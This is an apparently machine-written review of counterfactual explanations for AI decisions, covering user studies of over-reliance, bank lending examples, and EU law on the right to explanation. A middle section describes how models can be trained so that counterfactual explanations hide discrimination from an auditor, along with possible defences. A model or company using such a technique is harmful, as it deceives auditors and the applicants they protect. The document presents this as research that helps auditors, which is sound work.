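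Two 2026 studies found similar problems with other kinds of AI explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people who read explanations written by a language model relied on the AI more than people who saw only its prediction. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people got 37 percent of questions right alone, 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 49 percent after also seeing an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident.

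None of these experiments found that contrastive explanations helped people distinguish good advice from bad. Higher trust doesn't appear to be a good substitute for this ability. In Buçinca and colleagues' data, participants who felt more connected to the AI, on a scale that included trust, made more correct decisions (r = 0.26) but also followed more of its mistakes (r = 0.22).

### When people mistake the model for the world

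An explanation of an AI's prediction can also change what people believe about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people who learn that a feature affects a prediction come to believe that the feature affects the real outcome.

In one experiment, researchers asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The questions covered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as an office plant, seem irrelevant. A third kind, such as a penthouse apartment, is more likely to result from high pay than to cause it.

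Participants were in one of three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group also received a counterfactual for each factor. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. One asked whether they would expect people with an office plant to have higher salaries, which concerns association. The other asked whether they would recommend that Tom buy a plant in the hope of increasing his salary, which concerns the effect of an intervention. (They also rated their confidence in their answer about association.)

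The explanation group was significantly more willing to recommend these actions than either other group (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The prediction group didn't differ from the control group. The overall effect was small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation. It appeared across the less plausible factors, but not for education or whether someone worked in the public or private sector. People already thought those two mattered, which left less room for their ratings to rise.

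Learning about the AI's prediction raised people's answers about association, but adding the counterfactuals made no further significant difference. This helps test whether the main result may have come from a reasonable inference. The counterfactuals showed which way each factor pushed the prediction, and if the AI had learned from real salaries, this is some evidence that the factor goes with higher pay. People who reasoned this way should have raised their expectations as well as their recommendations. Their expectations didn't rise measurably, although a sample of 93 could easily miss a small change.

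Each counterfactual in this experiment explicitly described what the AI would have predicted, not Tom's real salary. Despite this careful wording, people read the counterfactuals as advice about life.

In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn repeated the three conditions and gave half of the groups a warning. They told all the warned groups that a factor could be correlated with higher salary without causing it. The control group's warning didn't mention AI, while the other two began "AI systems learn correlations in data". In the explanation group's warning, they added that the explanations were also about correlations, not what causes higher salaries.

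Without the warning, the explanation group again gave the highest ratings for recommended actions. The warning significantly lowered those ratings (p = 0.01), to about the level of the groups that had seen only a prediction, but made no significant difference in the other groups.

A short note can therefore remove much of the effect, at least for a few minutes. But ratings fell for almost all the factors, so the note may have made people more cautious in general instead of helping them identify the real causes. Its wording was also slightly inaccurate, because a counterfactual about an AI's prediction does describe a cause, but a cause of the prediction, not of the salary. Stating this in the note might correct the mistake without suggesting that the explanation is only about correlations.

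For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision, one of them counterfactual. When participants wanted information that an explanation didn't contain, they often invented an answer from what it did contain, without noticing. Giving them more explanations didn't reliably correct the mistake. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users what an explanation can't establish and offers one that can. In a test with 316 people, the chatbot made participants better at recognising unsupported conclusions, but the test didn't include counterfactual explanations.

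### From lay participants to professionals

Nearly all these participants were members of the public working online for small payments. Most of the studies assigned people to groups at random, so for these people and tasks, differences between the groups can be attributed to the explanations. Such results are enough to refute some general claims. For example, designers can't assume that people learn most from the explanation they like best.

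The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over to professionals. A doctor or loan officer may use the same system for years and have to answer for its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues also chose a task that people got right only about 30 percent of the time without help. Experts would have less to learn, and a foil based on the public's mistakes might be useless to them. For clinicians, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the treatment recommended by existing guidelines as the foil. They cite research in which clinicians said they would like this, but it doesn't show that clinicians would learn more.

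It isn't clear that expertise protects people from bad advice either. The experiments with the reversed app suggest that knowledge helps people notice absurd explanations, such as the claim that an empty stomach keeps a drinker under the limit, but the errors professionals encounter are usually subtler. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that experts often rely on AI much as other people do, and Xuan and colleagues cite a study that found widespread misuse of explanation tools among data scientists.

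Some researchers are trying to replace human participants with AI. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) instructs models to act as study participants with some technical knowledge, then compares their results with people's ranking of explanations. To simulate doctors or loan officers this way, researchers would still need results from real ones to check the models against.

It is also unknown whether the benefit would last over months of work with the system, because Buçinca and colleagues tested what people had learned within the same session.

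## Why a correct explanation is not enough to justify trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, while trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. An applicant may trust unfair lending software because the bank sent a clear explanation, or distrust sound software because the bank sent none.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck et al., 2022) traces the hope that explanations will build trust to an analogy with human experts. If a doctor's diagnosis surprises us, we can ask for an explanation and check it against what we know or with another doctor. The doctor also has a reason to be honest, because patients who catch one false explanation will doubt the next. Bordt and colleagues argue that this basis for trust fails if nobody can test the explanation, or if the two sides deal with each other only once. Both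 conditions often apply to a refused loan applicant.

### One true explanation from two different banks

Suppose a second bank uses the loan formula from the earlier examples but adds 25,000 to the sum for anyone who lives in certain postcodes. Few members of an ethnic minority live there, so the postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and a balance of 25,000 lives elsewhere, so the sum is 200,000 and the bank refuses. Any one of three changes to the input fields would have led to an approval:

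| Change to the application | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | Refused |
| Salary of 100,000 | 225,000 | Approved |
| Balance of 30,000 | 225,000 | Approved |
| A favoured postcode | 225,000 | Approved |

The bank writes, "We would have approved your loan if your salary had been 100,000 rather than 75,000." This is true, and anyone who can run the software could confirm it. The salary is also an actual cause of the refusal under Halpern's definition. But the first bank, which ignores postcodes, would have sent this applicant the same sentence, so the applicant can't use it to tell the two banks apart.

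The explanation covers only one case, so it does not show how the software treats anyone else. It also covers only one foil. If the applicant asked why the bank refused them but approved a neighbour across the postcode boundary with the same salary and balance, the salary could not be the answer, because only the postcode differs.

A full list of causes would still not show that the refusal was right. "Your salary was too low" could correctly explain what the software did even if salary were useless for predicting who repays. Bordt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Hildebrandt, who argues that under data protection law, companies must justify automated decisions, not just explain how the software reached them.

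The bank also had three true explanations to choose from, and it sent the one about salary, which doesn't embarrass it. It could reasonably defend leaving out the postcode, since few people would move house to get a loan and a search restricted to practical changes would exclude that option.

### When the two sides have opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own software want the most informative explanation and benefit from seeing several. A bank that expects a complaint would prefer an explanation that nobody can use against it.

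The bank can usually choose among many counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features, using a common type of decision model. The counterfactuals also depend on the model. For two models that gave a typical person the same decision, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one also worked for the other. On a breast cancer dataset, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while another with a similar error rate had none. A company can therefore influence its explanations by choosing between similarly accurate models, and an inspector who read the code would find nothing wrong with it.

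They conclude that complicated software has no "true internal reason" for a decision, so no explanation of it is the correct one. This goes too far for counterfactuals. At the second bank, the salary, the balance and the postcode each made a difference, and those are facts about the software regardless of what the bank wants people to believe. But no single reason outranks the others. The conclusion is more convincing for scores that measure how much each feature contributed, because methods such as LIME and SHAP define "contributed" differently and can give completely different scores for the same decision.

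Their practical point still holds, though. The applicant needed to know about the postcode, and a bank could leave it out without saying anything false.

### Models built to mislead an auditor

Besides selecting which explanations to give, a company can train its model so that the explanations mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks this way in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. They imagined an auditor who checks for discrimination by comparing how far people in two groups are from their counterfactuals, assuming that a shorter distance means less effort.

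The trick works because step-by-step searches, which start from the person's data, can get stuck far from the nearest counterfactual. Slack and colleagues trained networks in which the search gets stuck far away for everyone, but a small change to the starting point leads it to a much closer counterfactual for people in the favoured group. In one example, the change shifted a man's age by half a year. The company makes the change only when it advises people in the favoured group, and the auditor never sees it.

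These are the results for a network that predicted violent crime in US communities, using the search method of Wachter and colleagues:

| Communities predicted to be high-risk | Average distance to the counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Majority black | 35.7 |
| Other | 35.3 |
| Other, with the hidden change | 1.8 |

An auditor would compare the first two figures and see no problem. Across four search methods and two datasets, the hidden change made counterfactuals about 2 to 20 times closer. In Slack and colleagues' results, the manipulated networks ranged from 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one to 0.9 points more accurate, so accuracy sometimes fell slightly, although they say it did not. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) reports that feature scores can be manipulated too.

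A search of this kind still looks for inputs that change the decision, so rerunning the software would not expose the trick. The auditor wrongly believes that these counterfactuals are the nearest ones, which is far harder to check.

Slack and colleagues tried three defences:

| Defence | Effect on the manipulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start the search from a randomly shifted point | Advantage fell to 1.2 times | Accuracy fell to 75% |
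| Let the search change fewer features | Attack no longer found close counterfactuals | Little loss of accuracy |
| Use a network with a quarter of the parameters | Advantage fell substantially | Accuracy fell from 80% to 72% |

The second defence looks easiest, but it is less useful to someone who suspects discrimination, because the fewer features the search may change, the more likely it is to leave out the one that matters, such as the postcode.

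For the attack to work, the company has to know which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues tested the attack only on neural networks and against step-by-step searches. It wouldn't work on a formula as simple as the bank's.

### What an outside checker can do

The second bank's letter at least makes a definite claim, which one run of the software can check.

Comparing several explanations can also reveal what each one leaves out. Suppose the second bank writes to every refused applicant and states what salary would have been enough. For applicants with a balance of 25,000 dollars, that salary is 100,000 dollars if they live outside the favoured postcodes and 75,000 dollars if they live inside them. No letter mentions postcodes, but if an applicant from each group compared letters, they would find a difference of 25,000 dollars that their finances don't explain. The bank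 could make this difference harder to find by citing salary to some applicants and balance to others, which is a reason to require the same form of explanation for everyone.

Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner who can run the software should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. This seems right as advice to examiners, but the obvious test, changing only the postcode to see whether the decision changes, is also a counterfactual. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may resemble explanation methods, and say that what matters is that the examiner designs them. Their argument is therefore mainly against letting the company choose the counterfactuals. The company's letter is still useful, because an applicant who can't run the software can take the letter's claim to an examiner who can.

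The access an examiner needs depends on the question:

| Question | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|
| Is this explanation true? | The applicant's recorded data, and the version of the software that made the decision |
| Does the postcode affect decisions? | A list of all the inputs, and permission to run any combination of them |
| Is the postcode a proxy for ethnicity? | Data on who lives where |
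| Which step refused the applicant? | The code, or a reliable description of the steps |
| Does the company alter data before searching for an explanation? | The explanation software as well as the decision software |

The version matters because companies retrain their models, so an explanation that was true in March may be false in June. The proxy question is about the world, so running the model cannot answer it. Bordt and colleagues add that even an examiner with the source code and training data would struggle to argue that a company should have chosen a different but equally accurate model.

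### Whether causality is what trust lacks

*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviews 51 papers, many of which attribute the weakness of current explanations to a lack of causality. In this view, AI models learn correlations and their explanations reflect those correlations, so people have little reason to trust either. Carloni and colleagues favour basing explanations on causal concepts, which they see as the way to build reliable systems that are useful to people.

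They also state that nobody can yet provide causal explanations for AI. Like Chou and colleagues' similar conclusion, that is wrong about the decision model. Their own review shows why with an example from Zednik and Boelsen, who compare a bank's lending software with a model that predicts diabetes. The bank's software makes the lending decision itself, rather than approximating another process that does. The diabetes model only approximates the body, so a lower predicted risk after weight loss doesn't prove that losing weight lowers the risk.

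Zednik and Boelsen's contrast is useful, but it slightly overstates what counterfactuals can show in the bank's case. The review calls them "perfect guides to causal inference" there and gives the example of doubling the client's income. Changing the income figure shows exactly how the software responds, but it doesn't show the effects of a real raise.

An explanation must be causal to be true, because a claim about what made the difference is a causal claim. But a causal explanation can still fail to justify trust. The second bank's letter was entirely causal, and it failed the applicant because the bank had chosen what to mention and because the rule behind it was unfair. A better theory of causation would not fix either problem, though a causal model of the world would partly help by showing how ethnicity can affect decisions through the postcode.

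### The right to an explanation in EU law

In the European Union, a right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that no court had settled what this required. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

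A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. It also sent her information showing a very good credit score. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this was false, since her actual profile had rated her as not creditworthy.

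The Court of Justice held that people in her position have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used, so that they can contest the decision. It must also be concise and intelligible, even if the company's system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

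The Court then comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It said that, for profiling like this, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This allows a national court to accept such an explanation, but does not oblige companies to give one or guarantee that every counterfactual will be sufficient.

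The Court ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally override the customer's right. The disclosure requirement partly answers Bordt and colleagues' worry, because someone other than the company sees the protected material, but it still depends on the customer bringing a complaint.

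The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court reads this broadly. In 2023 it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). Legislators were still negotiating proposed changes to the GDPR in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

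The AI Act adds a second right for some of the cases that the GDPR doesn't reach. In the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, the right can apply even if a person made the final decision, as long as it rested mainly on the system's output. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

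It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the rules that classify the systems it covers as high-risk until 2 December 2027. One reading is that the right already exists, because Article 86 refers to a list of systems that is in the Act today. Another is that nobody can use the right until the classification rules apply, because no system on the list is legally high-risk before then. Companies seem more likely to adopt the second reading, at least until a court rules on it.

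The same regulation has a larger gap. For high-risk systems already in use before the classification rules apply, the Act will cover the operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that keeps its old software unchanged might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

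BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR should also apply to Article 86. It wants official guidelines to require that explanations give people enough information to recognise a violation of their rights and complain about it. No court has confirmed this reading of Article 86, but it follows the Court's reasoning, which tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision.

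### Which explanations would meet these duties

In its letter, the second bank explains how a change in the applicant's data would have led to a different result, which is the kind of information the Court said could be enough. But the bank doesn't disclose that it used the postcode, and the Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Together, the Court's two statements suggest that a single counterfactual is not enough when it leaves out an input that affected the result.

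| Explanation | Likely result under the GDPR judgment |
|---|---|
| One nearest counterfactual | Enough only if it doesn't hide other data that mattered |
| Every cause, plus practical counterfactuals (Baron) | Good fit, if the list is short |
| Actual causes in a model of the software's steps (Halpern) | Good fit for "procedure actually applied" |
| Contrastive explanation that includes the rule (Miller) | Good fit, since it adapts to what the listener knows |
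| Probability scores (LEWIS) | Doubtful alone, since they don't describe the procedure |
| Backtracking counterfactual | Doubtful, since it depends on the analyst's measure of closeness |
| The complete code or SCM | Not enough unless it is simple |

The last row conflicts with a view that Carloni and colleagues report, that giving people access to a system's causal model is enough to explain the system. The Court does not count a complete answer as an explanation if the customer can't follow it.

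The word "procedure" could matter a great deal for software with several stages. An applicant rejected by the two-stage bank's income filter would learn from counterfactuals that both income and debts had to change, but not that the bank never looked at the debts. That fact may be useful to an applicant who wants to complain that nobody considered the whole application.

The Court's phrase about varying a person's data most naturally means changing the inputs, which gives the applicant a required income of 100,000 dollars. After a raise, 85,000 would be enough, but that figure depends on how people save, and the judgment does not require a bank to know that. A bank could therefore comply with the law and still give applicants seeking recourse an exaggerated idea of what they need to earn.

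Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision, even when a person made it, and most methods in this field don't provide that. If a loan officer refuses an application after seeing a score, the explanation has to cover what the score contributed to the refusal. Rerunning the software shows how the score would have changed, but not whether the officer would have decided differently. That requires a causal model of the whole procedure, including the officer, who, unlike the software, can't repeat the decision under the same conditions.
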